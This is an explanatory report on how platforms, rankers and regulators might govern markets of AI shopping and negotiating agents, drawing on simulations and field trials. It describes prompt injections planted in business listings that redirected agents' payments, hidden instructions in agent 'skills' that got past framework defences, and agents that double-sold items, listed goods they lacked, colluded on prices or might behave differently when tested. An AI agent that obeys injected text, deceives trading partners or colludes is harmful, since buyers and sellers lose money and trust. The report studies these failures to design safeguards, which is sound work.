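# Governing markets of AI agents through platforms, ranking systems and regulators

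## Who stands between AI agents, and what they decide

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person or firm, such as searching, writing messages, negotiating, booking and paying. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Agents with different principals mostly meet through intermediaries, which shape how they interact. A platform operates the place where agents trade and controls entry, search and the actions open to them. A ranker is the system that sets the order in which offers, documents or agents appear. A regulator sets market rules for a public aim such as fairness or efficiency. In game theory, a mediator is any party that changes the options, payments or information of self-interested players to steer them towards a better outcome. One company can hold several of these roles, and an AI system can carry out any of them.

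Governing a market of agents means choosing the rules that intermediaries apply and checking how they apply them. A single ordinary purchase raises all the questions that *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) lists for such rules to settle: which actions agents may take, what information they can see, who resolves their conflicts and what happens after a violation.

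### One purchase, from request to dispute

Suppose a traveller asks her personal agent for a hotel room near the sea for two nights, at under $200 a night. The hotels have their own agents, which answer questions and take bookings.

Each hotel decides whether a traveler's agent may look at its rooms before the agent can search them. Until recently, a company either blocked agents or let them sign in as the customer, with all the customer's powers. The Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard, adds options between these two. A hotel can let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest signs in, and take a booking only with the guest's approval. It can also choose whose agents to admit. On a marketplace that lists many hotels, the platform makes many of these decisions for all of them.

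Her agent then needs a ranked shortlist. The ranking may come from a booking site, a search engine or the company that runs her agent, and whichever company produces it may have a stake in the result. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its personal agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that shoppers who leave the search to Muse also give Meta more influence over which sellers they discover.

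Next the traveller's agent tries to ask for a late checkout and offer $170 a night. The channel determines whether it can. On a web page, it can only fill in the boxes that the hotel provides. Through an API, an interface built for programs, it can send only the kinds of request that the hotel's developers foresaw. To bargain freely, it has to converse with the hotel's own agent. Under the Personal Agent Protocol, each side declares whether a person or an AI is speaking, and the right to view an account is separate from the right to change it.

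Card networks have their own entry rules for agents at the payment stage. According to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), a talk written for Nordic merchants, Visa runs a directory and a protocol to help merchants tell verified agents from other automated traffic, and Mastercard lets only registered agents transact. Intermediaries also decide spending limits. Meta had to work with its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits in Muse's first week because purchases exceeded what either company expected.

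If the traveller says she never approved the second night, someone has to settle the dispute. According to Birch, the merchant must be able to establish which agent placed the order, for whom it acted, and whether that person told it to place the order. A hotel that cannot establish all three has no good way to handle fraud or an honest complaint.

Several protocols, meaning shared technical formats, carry the traffic between these parties:

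- The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar or a booking system.
- Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google, carries messages and tasks between agents that different companies have built.
- The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google, attaches signed evidence of what the user authorised to a payment.
- OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) give an agent access to a store's checkout.
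- The Personal Agent Protocol covers how an agent finds a company, signs its user in and deals with the company, and leaves payments to later extensions.

Whoever writes a protocol determines which choices are available and to whom, though not the outcome of any particular sale. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) names the developers of the Personal Agent Protocol as Sierra, Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. The list includes makers of agents, a payment processor and a very large retailer, but no consumer organisation.

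### How far such trade had spread by late 2026

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by 21 October. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and purchases averaged over $200. The number of set-ups overstates regular use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports, from internal Meta data, that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. Those data come from some weeks after the launch, perhaps before Zuckerberg's count.

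OpenAI launched its rival assistant, Dots, in September for subscribers who pay $100 a month. On 2 December it opened Dots to the $20 tier and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

Agents made less than 1% of Black Friday and Cyber Monday transactions in 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which the fraud-prevention company compiled from its own network of merchants, puts agent-placed orders that weekend at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. These figures can both be true if agents bought almost nothing in 2025.

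Much larger published figures measure AI's wider role in shopping rather than orders placed by agents. Salesforce had projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion of $357 billion in worldwide spending that week, and Adobe recorded 91% more AI-generated traffic to US retail sites than a year earlier. Forter separates such measures from its own count of agent-placed orders, which the agent itself completed. AI-referred traffic counts shoppers who click through from an assistant, and AI-influenced sales include any purchase in which AI played a part.

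Forter's data also show that few of these orders involved an agent on the seller's side. In the week of 23 November, 80% went through store pages made for human shoppers, where the agent filled the cart and typed in the card details. The other 20% used ACP or UCP. In early September the split was roughly the reverse, with 15% going through store pages. Muse, which works through store pages, arrived after that and by late November placed 53% of agent orders on the network. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the market to move away from agents that navigate sites as people do, though with uneven uptake because some businesses are wary of giving up their customer relationships. For now, few purchases have an agent on both sides, and evidence on how agents treat one another comes largely from experiments and theory.

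### Why good agents can make a bad market

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) introduces agent markets with a case like this one, in which two travellers want the same hotel room. Adding a choice to the case shows the central difficulty. Each traveller's agent can either send the hotel one serious offer or flood it with hundreds of requests, probing for the lowest price and trying to get in first. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Each cell gives traveller A's payoff, then traveller B's, after costs.

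| | B's agent sends one offer | B's agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent sends one offer** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A's agent floods** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by flooding whether B's agent sends one offer (4 against 3) or floods (2 against 1). B faces the same payoffs, so both agents flood and each traveller gets 2. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Most of this literature defines welfare as the sum of the payoffs to the principals. Here welfare is 4, but it would have been 6 if each agent had sent one offer.

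Each agent served its principal as well as it could given what the other was doing, so neither made a mistake or disobeyed anyone. More loyal or capable agents would only have reached the flood sooner. Principals can fall into the same trap earlier, when they choose which agents to deploy (the agent design game).

An intermediary can stop the flooding by changing the payoffs. If it charges more than 1 for flooding, a single offer becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does, because flooding now brings less than 3 against a single offer and less than 1 against a flood. Welfare rises to 6, and nobody pays the charge. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose such micro-taxes against brute-force negotiation and rapid automated queries, while granting that they carry risks. An obvious one is that the charge also falls on agents with a good reason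 to send many messages.

The table leaves out the hotel, and whether an outcome counts as an improvement depends on whose payoffs are added up. Suppose the players were two hotels with the same payoffs, choosing between "hold the price high" in place of the single offer and "undercut" in place of the flood. The equilibrium would then be ordinary price competition, which lowers the hotels' combined payoff by 2 but leaves their guests better off. Agents that learned to sustain the 3, 3 outcome would be colluding, meaning coordinating as competitors in a way that leaves customers worse off. A platform that added up only its sellers' payoffs would record this collusion as an improvement. Agents can collude without a secret agreement. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites economic research in which pricing algorithms reached prices above the competitive level by observing market signals, and Lee and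 colleagues cite work in which agents built on language models divided up a market without being instructed to.

"Welfare of AI agents" can also mean the interests of the agents themselves, if they have any. Work on agent markets barely covers this. Birch says that agents have no money, rights or liabilities, and adds "(Yet.)".

Flooding and collusion both arise from the combination of agents, so testing one agent at a time can miss them. This is the core of the argument that making each agent safe does not make the market safe. *Distributional AGI Safety*, which mostly discusses future networks, warns that interacting agents may behave harmfully in ways that nobody could predict from the properties of each one. It takes the examples of collusion and coordination failure from a 2025 paper on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues. Some experimental evidence supports the warning. Lee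 and colleagues point to a study in which populations of individually unbiased agents developed shared conventions and strong collective biases.

Competition can also put safe agents at a disadvantage. Safety checks take computing power and time, so a careful agent is slower and more expensive than a careless one, and it loses business unless customers can see that it is safer and will pay more for that. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let agents charge more, but they concede that the costs and risks of complex tasks cannot always be estimated in advance.

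Speed is another problem. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by the same group, recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse usually attributed to automated trading programs that reacted to one another faster than people could step in. The paper also cites preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. The sum of payoffs does not measure this effect, because moving $50 from one principal to another does not change the total.

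*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of protection: the design of the market, minimum safety standards that each agent must meet to enter it, monitoring, and outside regulation. As the paper acknowledges, the layers make up for one another's gaps only if they tend to fail for different reasons. This is hard to achieve if the agents and the AI systems that monitor them run on the same few models. The framework is also meant for a large future network and has not been tested, though the incentive problem it addresses can arise between just two agents. The argument is hopeful in one respect, because overseers can watch and regulate transactions between agents, which may be easier than controlling the hidden reasoning of one very powerful system.

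### Who should set the rules

One view is that markets will mostly correct themselves. An agent can compare far more sellers than a person can and loses little by switching, so an intermediary that ranks badly or charges too much should lose business. Birch expects agents to be quicker than people to go elsewhere when they find a misspelt web domain or a missing tax number. Li expects more businesses to take part once agents have shown that they can operate safely. Self-correction seems plausible for faults that a principal or an agent can detect. It would help the two travellers much less, because they gain nothing by changing agents, and the same is true of a shopper who never learns which hotels the ranker left out.

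Others want platforms designed to steer agents from the start. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that on the present course a vast agent economy will arise by accident, closely tied to the human one, and that its designers should build in rules and incentives beforehand. When two agents want the same room, they propose that both bid and that the one that gives way receives a payment, which it spends on something its user cares about more. Lee and colleagues suggest simpler tools, such as a cap on how many scarce appointments the agents of well-resourced users can take. But whoever steers the agents often earns money from the result, as Meta would from its fee on sales.

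Some look to public institutions to govern agents. Birch welcomes the card networks' schemes but notes that they show only that an agent is registered with a network. On their own, they do not give a merchant portable, legally recognised proof of who the principal is and what that principal authorised. He looks for that proof in eIDAS, the European Union's legal framework for electronic identification. A more general argument for public rules is that no single platform controls how far trouble among agents can spill into the wider economy, because that depends on the choices of many firms and users. But public rules are slow. The EU adopted the original eIDAS regulation in July 2014 and it took effect two years later, whereas agent orders on Forter's network grew sixteenfold between the start of September and the end of November 2026.

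## Measuring whether a market of agents is safe and serves its users

Whoever sets the rules for a market of agents needs a way to tell whether a rule has helped. A market can complete many deals and still serve people badly, so counting completed deals is not enough, though they are the easiest thing to count. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), a benchmark in which AI sellers compete in auctions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 77.9% of the time and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 won 67.8%, but Opus earned more in total because it made $2.22 per win against Gemini's $1.83.

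A fuller assessment covers how much buyers gain compared with the most they could have gained, how buyers and sellers share the benefit, and how many completed sales involved something unsafe.

### What buyers gain, and how the two sides share it

Consumer surplus is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus the price paid. Nobody can observe what a purchase is worth to a real shopper, but in a simulation the researchers decide it. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, use this formula for each transaction in a simulated market:

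utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. The researchers chose that multiple so that, at the average price, the customer gains exactly as much as the restaurant takes in.

One of their invented customers, Alice Babel, wants a crispy flautas plate at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her target price is $10.99. If that is also the average price, the meal is worth $21.98 to her. Suppose three restaurants serve the dish, at prices made up for this example:

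| Restaurant | Price | Amenities | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10.99 | seating and music | 21.98 × 1 − 10.99 | $10.99 |
| B | $9.99 | seating and music | 21.98 × 1 − 9.99 | $11.99 |
| C | $8.99 | music only | 21.98 × 0 − 8.99 | −$8.99 |

B is the best choice for Alice, but an agent that orders from A still gets her 92% of the possible gain. An agent that buys the cheapest plate orders from C and leaves her worse off than if she had bought nothing. The rule is harsh, since most people would get some pleasure from a meal indoors, but it lets the researchers add up utility over all customers to get consumer welfare and compare that total with the highest one the market's prices and menus allow.

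Consumer welfare leaves out the sellers. If Alice switches from A to B, she gains a dollar and the restaurants together take in a dollar less. Total welfare includes sellers, but it does not change when money moves between buyers and sellers. In the simplest market in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), buyers and sellers share a surplus of 260 per period, whatever the price. Consumers received 91% of it in one group of markets run by standard pricing algorithms, and 78% in markets that included one more learning method.

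Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* scores a single negotiation by outcome optimality, the share of the available gain that an agent wins for its user. Suppose a traveller would pay up to $200 for a hotel room and the hotel would accept as little as $150. If her agent settles at $190, she gets $10 of the $50 between the two limits, so the score is 0.2.

How long agents take to reach a deal also matters. In the bargaining experiments of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of agents realised 94.8% of the possible surplus when the buyer made the first proposal. But they took about three rounds, compared with one in the computed benchmark, and deducting for the delay lowered the figure to 66.7%.

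### A simulated market with agents on both sides

Magentic Marketplace, which Microsoft released in October 2025, gives every customer and every business an agent. The customer's agent searches, messages businesses, receives order proposals and pays. Business agents answer questions and make proposals, but cannot contact a customer first. Bansal and colleagues used synthetic data for Mexican restaurants and building contractors, and ran markets with 33 customers and 99 businesses, and with 100 customers and 300 businesses.

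The researchers varied the search step to find out where agents lose value. In the realistic version, called lexical search, an agent writes its own query and gets pages of ten results matched on menu items. In the ideal version, it receives the three best-matching businesses straight away. They also computed what simple rules would achieve without agents, such as picking at random among restaurants that serve the right dishes, or buying from the cheapest of them without checking amenities.

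Agents built on the leading commercial models beat both of those rules when they used lexical search, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the optimum with ideal search. So the agents could question businesses and choose well among good candidates, and most of the loss came from the earlier step of finding those candidates.

Raising the number of results from three to 100 reduced consumer welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The project's summary page, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, gives the totals behind some of these percentages. Sonnet 4 fell from about 1,800 to 600, against an optimum of about 2,200. GPT-4o's drop was small, but it started at only about 1,550. A platform that compared only the percentage drops would have chosen GPT-4o over GPT-4.1, which still achieved about 1,700 with 100 results.

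Contacting more businesses did not solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to more than a hundred, and its customers still ended up worse off. Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suspect that messages to poor matches fill up an agent's working memory and bring in poor proposals early, which is harmful because agents tend to accept the first proposal they receive.

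That tendency was the study's most lopsided result. Agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never the third, which the researchers describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The exact size of the advantage deserves little weight, because the restaurant shares Microsoft published are all whole fifteenths (93.3%, 86.7%, 6.7%), which suggests that each is based on about 15 choices. The direction of the bias is much better supported, because it held for every model that could complete purchases.

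If agents rarely wait for more than one offer, a restaurant gains more by replying a second sooner than by cutting its price, although the first offer may also be the best one. A platform could collect proposals for a short time and deliver them together, but the study did not test this remedy. The order of the search results, as distinct from the order of replies, hardly affected the leading models.

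The researchers also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. They compared an honest description with five tactics:

- fake credentials, such as a Michelin listing
- invented reviews and customer numbers
- warnings about food poisoning at competing restaurants
- a basic prompt injection, meaning text written to pass as an instruction to the agent that reads it, which ordered agents to choose this restaurant
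- a stronger injection posing as an emergency alert, which claimed that competitors were closed or under investigation

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all five. Gemini 2.5 Flash withstood most of them but was vulnerable to the fake emergency in the restaurant market. Injections against GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often diverted every payment to the cheating business. Fake credentials and reviews also worked on the two small models.

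All these models are now out of date. Microsoft's follow-up tested newer ones on bargaining over a single product, without rerunning the market. The seller always opened above the buyer's limit. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always closed the deal, but their outcome optimality was at or near zero. Microsoft also scored "due diligence", the share of an agent's steps that match those of a simple competent negotiator. The older GPT-4.1 failed on both scores in 95% of tasks. The three newer models bargained diligently in roughly 90% of tasks but still got poor prices. Explicitly telling GPT-5.4 to fight for its user raised its outcome score by only 0.12. Because each task had only one seller, the test cannot show whether the newer models would still take the first of several offers.

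Other experiments from 2026 suggest that the remaining weaknesses also persist. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent running on GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort contacted 3.8 buyers on average, but sold to the buyer who valued the item most only 46.5% of the time. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave a fictional brand the same specifications as a well-known one and added sales copy to test persuasion. Claims of authority and customer testimonials displaced the known brand from the recommendation 50% to 73% of the time, whereas anchoring, scarcity and loss aversion did so 9.6% to 12.9% of the time. This looks worse than Microsoft's result for the leading models. One likely reason is that the products were identical on paper, so they differed only in a credential that the model could not check.

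### Why a completed sale can still be unsafe

Each customer in Magentic Marketplace has one need, and agents carry no history from one deal to the next. Agents in a second-hand market do have such a history, and a promise to one buyer can conflict with a promise to another. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a market with 100 agents that both buy and sell. Each agent began with a few items drawn from a public sample of eBay listings, a lowest acceptable price for its own goods, and a buying goal with a maximum price.

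The researchers ran three base markets for 30 simulated days: one in which every agent used GPT-5.5, one with only DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one with only GPT-5.4-mini. They then copied each market as it stood on day 30, switched the same 20 agents to the model being tested, and ran the copy for seven more days. They tested five models under three sets of instructions in each market, for a total of 45 continuations. The ordinary instructions told agents to describe goods truthfully and list only what they owned. A second set added sales targets and deadlines. The third, adversarial set told agents to get money out of others, for example by listing goods they did not have.

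BazaarBench tracks six types of failure through five stages: the agent considers the failure in its recorded reasoning, attempts it, reaches another participant with it, gets a response, and completes it. The counts below come from the GPT-5.5 base market, under ordinary instructions.

| Failure | Attempted | Carried through |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating an item's condition | 0 | 0 |
| Listing an item the seller does not have | 56 | 28 |
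| Promising one item to several buyers | 150 | 141 |
| Confirming a deal before delivery or inspection | 156 | 88 |
| Exposing or requesting private details, or moving payment or contact off the platform | 2,052 | 49 |
| Making an unsupported claim about reputation | 13 | 0 |

A platform that considered only attempts would put nearly all its effort into privacy. The last column suggests focusing on double promises, which almost always ended with the same item sold twice or a disappointed buyer. All five tested models made such promises under ordinary instructions.

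The platform records a sale as complete when both parties confirm it, but their confirmation does not verify anything about the goods. In one continuation, a seller running on GPT-5.5 had a single Galaxy tablet. It promised the tablet to one buyer for $27 and offered it to another as a backup. It noted in its reasoning that a double sale would be "problematic", but then confirmed both deals, and the platform counted both as completed sales.

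To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues compared completed sales with separate records of who owned each item and what condition it was in. They divided the number of bad sales by the number of all sales the parties had committed to, either by accepting an offer or by arranging a handover.

| Sales by the tested agents | Ordinary | Deadlines | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 916 | 1,084 | 1,109 |
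| Completed, but the unit had gone to another buyer | 126 | 137 | 176 |
| Completed, but the seller never had the item | 13 | 13 | 73 |
| Completed, with only the condition overstated | 2 | 0 | 121 |
| **Share completed with missing or overstated goods** | **15.4%** | **13.8%** | **33.4%** |

Under ordinary instructions, nearly all the bad sales were double sales. The simulated platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, and although sellers can see the offers they have accepted, nothing clearly marks a unit as already promised. Reserving items at acceptance could therefore eliminate much of the 15.4%. This would help much less against the adversarial agents, because the bad sales they added were mostly of nonexistent or misdescribed goods.

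Averages also don't show how much the models differed. Adversarial instructions raised the share of bad sales from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for GPT-5.5. With deadlines, attempts to promise an item twice rose from 71 to 107, but the share of sales that completed with missing or overstated goods fell slightly.

The fraud barely showed in the platform's own statistics. The platform counted 86% of deals involving the tested agents as completed under ordinary instructions and 83% under adversarial ones. But average weekly earnings per tested agent rose from $20.19 to $32.80, mostly through sales of items the sellers never had.

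Buyers had little chance to protect themselves, because the inspection tool returned the listing's stored quality figure without checking the item. Wang and colleagues therefore rescored the results as if every inspection revealed the truth and buyers then refused bad items. Completion fell to 70% under ordinary instructions and 56% under adversarial ones. Earnings became $17.65 and $18.18 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error, so cheating no longer raises earnings if buyers can check the goods. However, the rescoring used finished deals, and agents that faced working inspections might have switched to frauds that inspection cannot catch. The earnings comparison also depends on how the researchers treated a few implausibly high purchase costs. Without that rule, neither earnings difference is distinguishable from zero.

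The main result, the rise from 15.4% to 33.4%, is based on inventory records. For failures that depend on the wording of messages, the researchers used GPT-5 as a judge. Human reviewers agreed with its verdicts on 188 of 200 sampled cases, although GPT-5 was given information about which model and instructions it was assessing.

Safety figures can mislead if they are reported without the amount of trade lost, because an agent can avoid fraud by never buying anything. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) trained a small model to shop in a market where one dishonest seller operates under many names. The model detected more than 87% of the fake identities, but it made a purchase less than 13% of the time.

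### What users notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then spent a week posting offers and haggling on Slack without consulting the employees.

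Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was binding. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which a participant acquired the same snowboard he already owned. The participants then brought in their goods and exchanged them.

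Random assignment separated the effect of the model from that of the person and the goods. Participants completed 2.07 more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same seller and buyer traded the same broken folding bike in two markets, for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates may be somewhat too high, because agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have found better partners as well as bargaining harder. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices.

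The participants hardly noticed any of this. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both parties. They were slightly more satisfied with individual deals by Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

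A sample of 28 is too small to show that people noticed no difference. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant at the usual threshold, and a modest real preference could easily fall short of that. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, trading in a friendly market for small sums. But they saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, whereas an ordinary customer sees one price and cannot know what a better agent would have paid.

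A platform that relied on satisfaction surveys would have concluded that both groups were equally well served. Measuring total welfare would not have revealed the price gap either. Finding this kind of loss requires comparing the prices different agents get for the same item.

### Which measure answers which question

Deal outcomes alone are not enough to assess a market of agents. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, found that models differ in how much they deceive, how accurately they calculate and how well they follow instructions, and that scores based only on outcomes hide these differences. An assessment should therefore start from the questions the platform or regulator needs to answer, and collect the records needed to answer each one.

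| Question | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Do buyers get good deals? | Consumer welfare as a share of the optimum, beside the result of a simple rule such as "buy the cheapest" | Known values, prices and requirements |
| Who gets the benefit? | Surplus of each side, or the position of the price between the two limits | The limits of both parties |
| Was a good result skill or luck? | Due diligence | A log of the agent's steps |
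| Are completed sales sound? | Share of committed sales completed with missing or misdescribed goods | Records of goods that do not depend on the listing |
| Does caution block honest trade? | Purchase rate and surplus, beside the fraud detection rate | Knowledge of which sellers are honest |
| Do weaker agents cost their users money? | Prices for the same item under randomly assigned agents | Control over who gets which agent |
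| Are users content? | Survey | Enough respondents |

Simulation suits questions that require hidden information or deliberate harm to answer. A platform can't expect customers to report their true limits honestly, and it shouldn't expose them to invented health warnings to test whether their agents believe them. A sensible order is to compute the best possible outcome and the results of simple rules before running any agents, then test ordinary behaviour, and then add pressure and attacks. In BazaarBench, double sales happened even without bad instructions, so a tester of its adversarial agents who skipped the ordinary run would have wrongly blamed the instructions.

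Simulated rates do not carry over to real markets. Wang and colleagues say their rates are not estimates of fraud on a live platform. In their simulated market, nobody received a parcel, complained or demanded a refund. In Magentic Marketplace, neither side learns from experience, so the study cannot show whether businesses would race to reply first or whether customers would abandon an agent that kept choosing badly.

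Another weakness is that BazaarBench has only one continuation for each combination of market, model and instructions. When the researchers repeated individual decisions with identical inputs, 4% to 8% of the actions changed, but they did not rerun whole weeks to see how far such changes spread. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026), which rebuilt an older simulation of financial trading, argues that independent teams should reproduce market models before anyone trusts them, and that complex models need this most. Microsoft and the BazaarBench team have both released their code, so other teams can try to reproduce their results.

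Field evidence comes from real goods and real preferences, but it has limits, as in Project Deal, which had a small group of participants, no attackers and no known optimum. Project Deal's most reusable feature is that it ran markets in parallel and made only one of them binding. A platform could copy this by having a second agent negotiate for the same customers without completing any purchase, then comparing the prices. This would work only if the sellers' agents agreed to negotiate deals that might never be completed. For a live trial, the platform could instead assign agents at random for small purchases, cap what anyone can lose, and check a sample of the delivered goods against their listings.

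## Admitting agents and rating them

The sellers that took money for nonexistent goods in BazaarBench had already been admitted to the market. A platform can screen agents before admitting them and rate them afterwards so that customers avoid the bad ones. Both methods fail if the platform cannot tell which agents belong to the same owner. Someone who can open a hundred accounts can abandon any with a bad record and use the others to write good reviews, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

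### What a platform can require at entry

An agent's name or number gives little protection, because its owner can delete the agent and start another within seconds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, points out that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not work on agents. The platform therefore needs an identifier tied to a legal person, meaning a human or company that a court can hold responsible. A hotel can then find out whether 300 requests in a minute come from 300 travellers or from one, and a cheated guest knows whom to sue.

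Such identifiers reduce owners' privacy. If an agent shows its owner's name to every hotel it queries, every hotel learns who is planning a trip. The platform can give hotels a pseudonym instead, but then it holds a record of everyone's shopping. Strict checks also exclude hobbyists and small foreign firms whose documents the platform cannot verify. Determined owners can evade the checks by setting up several companies or renting accounts from people who have already passed.

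A platform that knows who owns an agent still needs to know what the agent may do. It can demand proof of delegated authority, such as a signed statement that the traveller's agent may book one room for two nights at up to $200 a night. This would settle the earlier dispute over whether she approved the second night. But the statement also reveals her limit, and a hotel that reads it has little reason to accept $170. It would be safer for the payment processor to check the limit and tell the hotel only that the booking is within it. Part of this system already exists in Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made the purchase.

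Proof of authority does not help if someone tricks the agent into a bad purchase within its limits. The proof is also harder to follow when agents create other agents to do part of the work. Reid and colleagues advise generally giving a new agent only some of the permissions of the agent that created it.

A platform can also ask for a record of past conduct. This rewards good behaviour over time, but it is the requirement most exposed to Sybil attacks. Suppose an honest hotel has 40 reviews that average 4.6 stars. A bad hotel has ten reviews from real guests that average 2.0, and its owner adds 90 five-star reviews from accounts of his own. The new average is (10 × 2 + 90 × 5) / 100 = 4.7, so the bad hotel now ranks higher. If the platform accepts reviews only after a paid stay, the owner must pay a booking fee for each fake one. Treating newcomers with suspicion makes it harder to escape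 a bad record by starting again, but it also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A record that follows an agent across platforms also reveals a good deal about its owner's habits to each platform.

Deposits work even when the platform can't tell that two agents share an owner. Suppose a fraud earns $200 and the platform catches one in four. If cheats forfeit their deposit when caught, a deposit of $800 cancels the expected profit, because 0.25 × $800 = $200. An owner who wants to cheat through 100 agents has to deposit $80,000. The requirement also excludes honest people who don't have $800 to spare. Insurance would be cheaper for them because they would pay only a premium, but someone would have to estimate how risky each agent is. A cheat can still profit under either arrangement by committing one very large fraud, or several small ones before the first victim complains.

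The last option is a test before entry, for example a simulated market in which the agent has one tablet and two interested buyers. This can catch incompetent agents and those that cheat with little provocation. The test takes computing time, and a thorough tester may want to see prompts that the developer regards as trade secrets. A deeper problem, according to Reid and colleagues, is that an agent can act differently in two identical runs and adapts to the agents around it, so its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the market. A developer can also submit a well-behaved version and deploy another, though unannounced tests after entry would make that riskier for the developer.

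Each of these requirements keeps out some honest agents, so it makes sense to match them to the harm an agent could do. A platform might let any agent search, require proof of authority for payments, and ask only sellers for deposits.

### What registries and developers disclose

Most of these checks are easiest on a platform whose members have agreed to common rules. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents or to shut agents down. Registries could partly fill this gap, but Reid and colleagues judge that identity registries and reputation systems for open environments are still largely immature.

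MIT's Project NANDA, one of the more ambitious efforts, is assembling a registry that many institutions would operate together. It would attach reputation signals to each agent, such as accuracy, timeliness and the number of incidents. Those signals come from agents' reports about one another, so a group of agents could inflate their own scores or ruin a rival's, and no operator would be responsible for the result. The system is still under development, and Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed agents capturing such infrastructure at scale.

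Agents already enrol themselves. In AI Village, a project by the organisation Sage in which frontier agents share an environment, the agents' task was to interact with outside agents. They registered in public directories such as Mycelnet and built a public contact point on GitHub.

Agents also write many of the tools that other agents find in directories. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Coding agents now write a great deal of ordinary software, so the increase doesn't measure harm. But it suggests that publishing a tool now takes very little effort, which makes it harder for anyone to review them all.

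Unreviewed tools can be dangerous. According to the same report, Qu and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the documentation of agent add-ons called "skills" and regularly got past the defences of four major agent frameworks. Digital signatures would let an agent check who published a tool and whether anyone has altered it since, but they would not stop a dishonest publisher from signing a harmful tool.

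Companies that make agents often don't publish safety information that a platform could use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries. Only four agents came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it. Most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, so a hotel with special rules for agents may not know when to apply them.

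Missing documents do not prove that developers skipped the tests. The researchers relied on public information and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also predates Muse and Dots.

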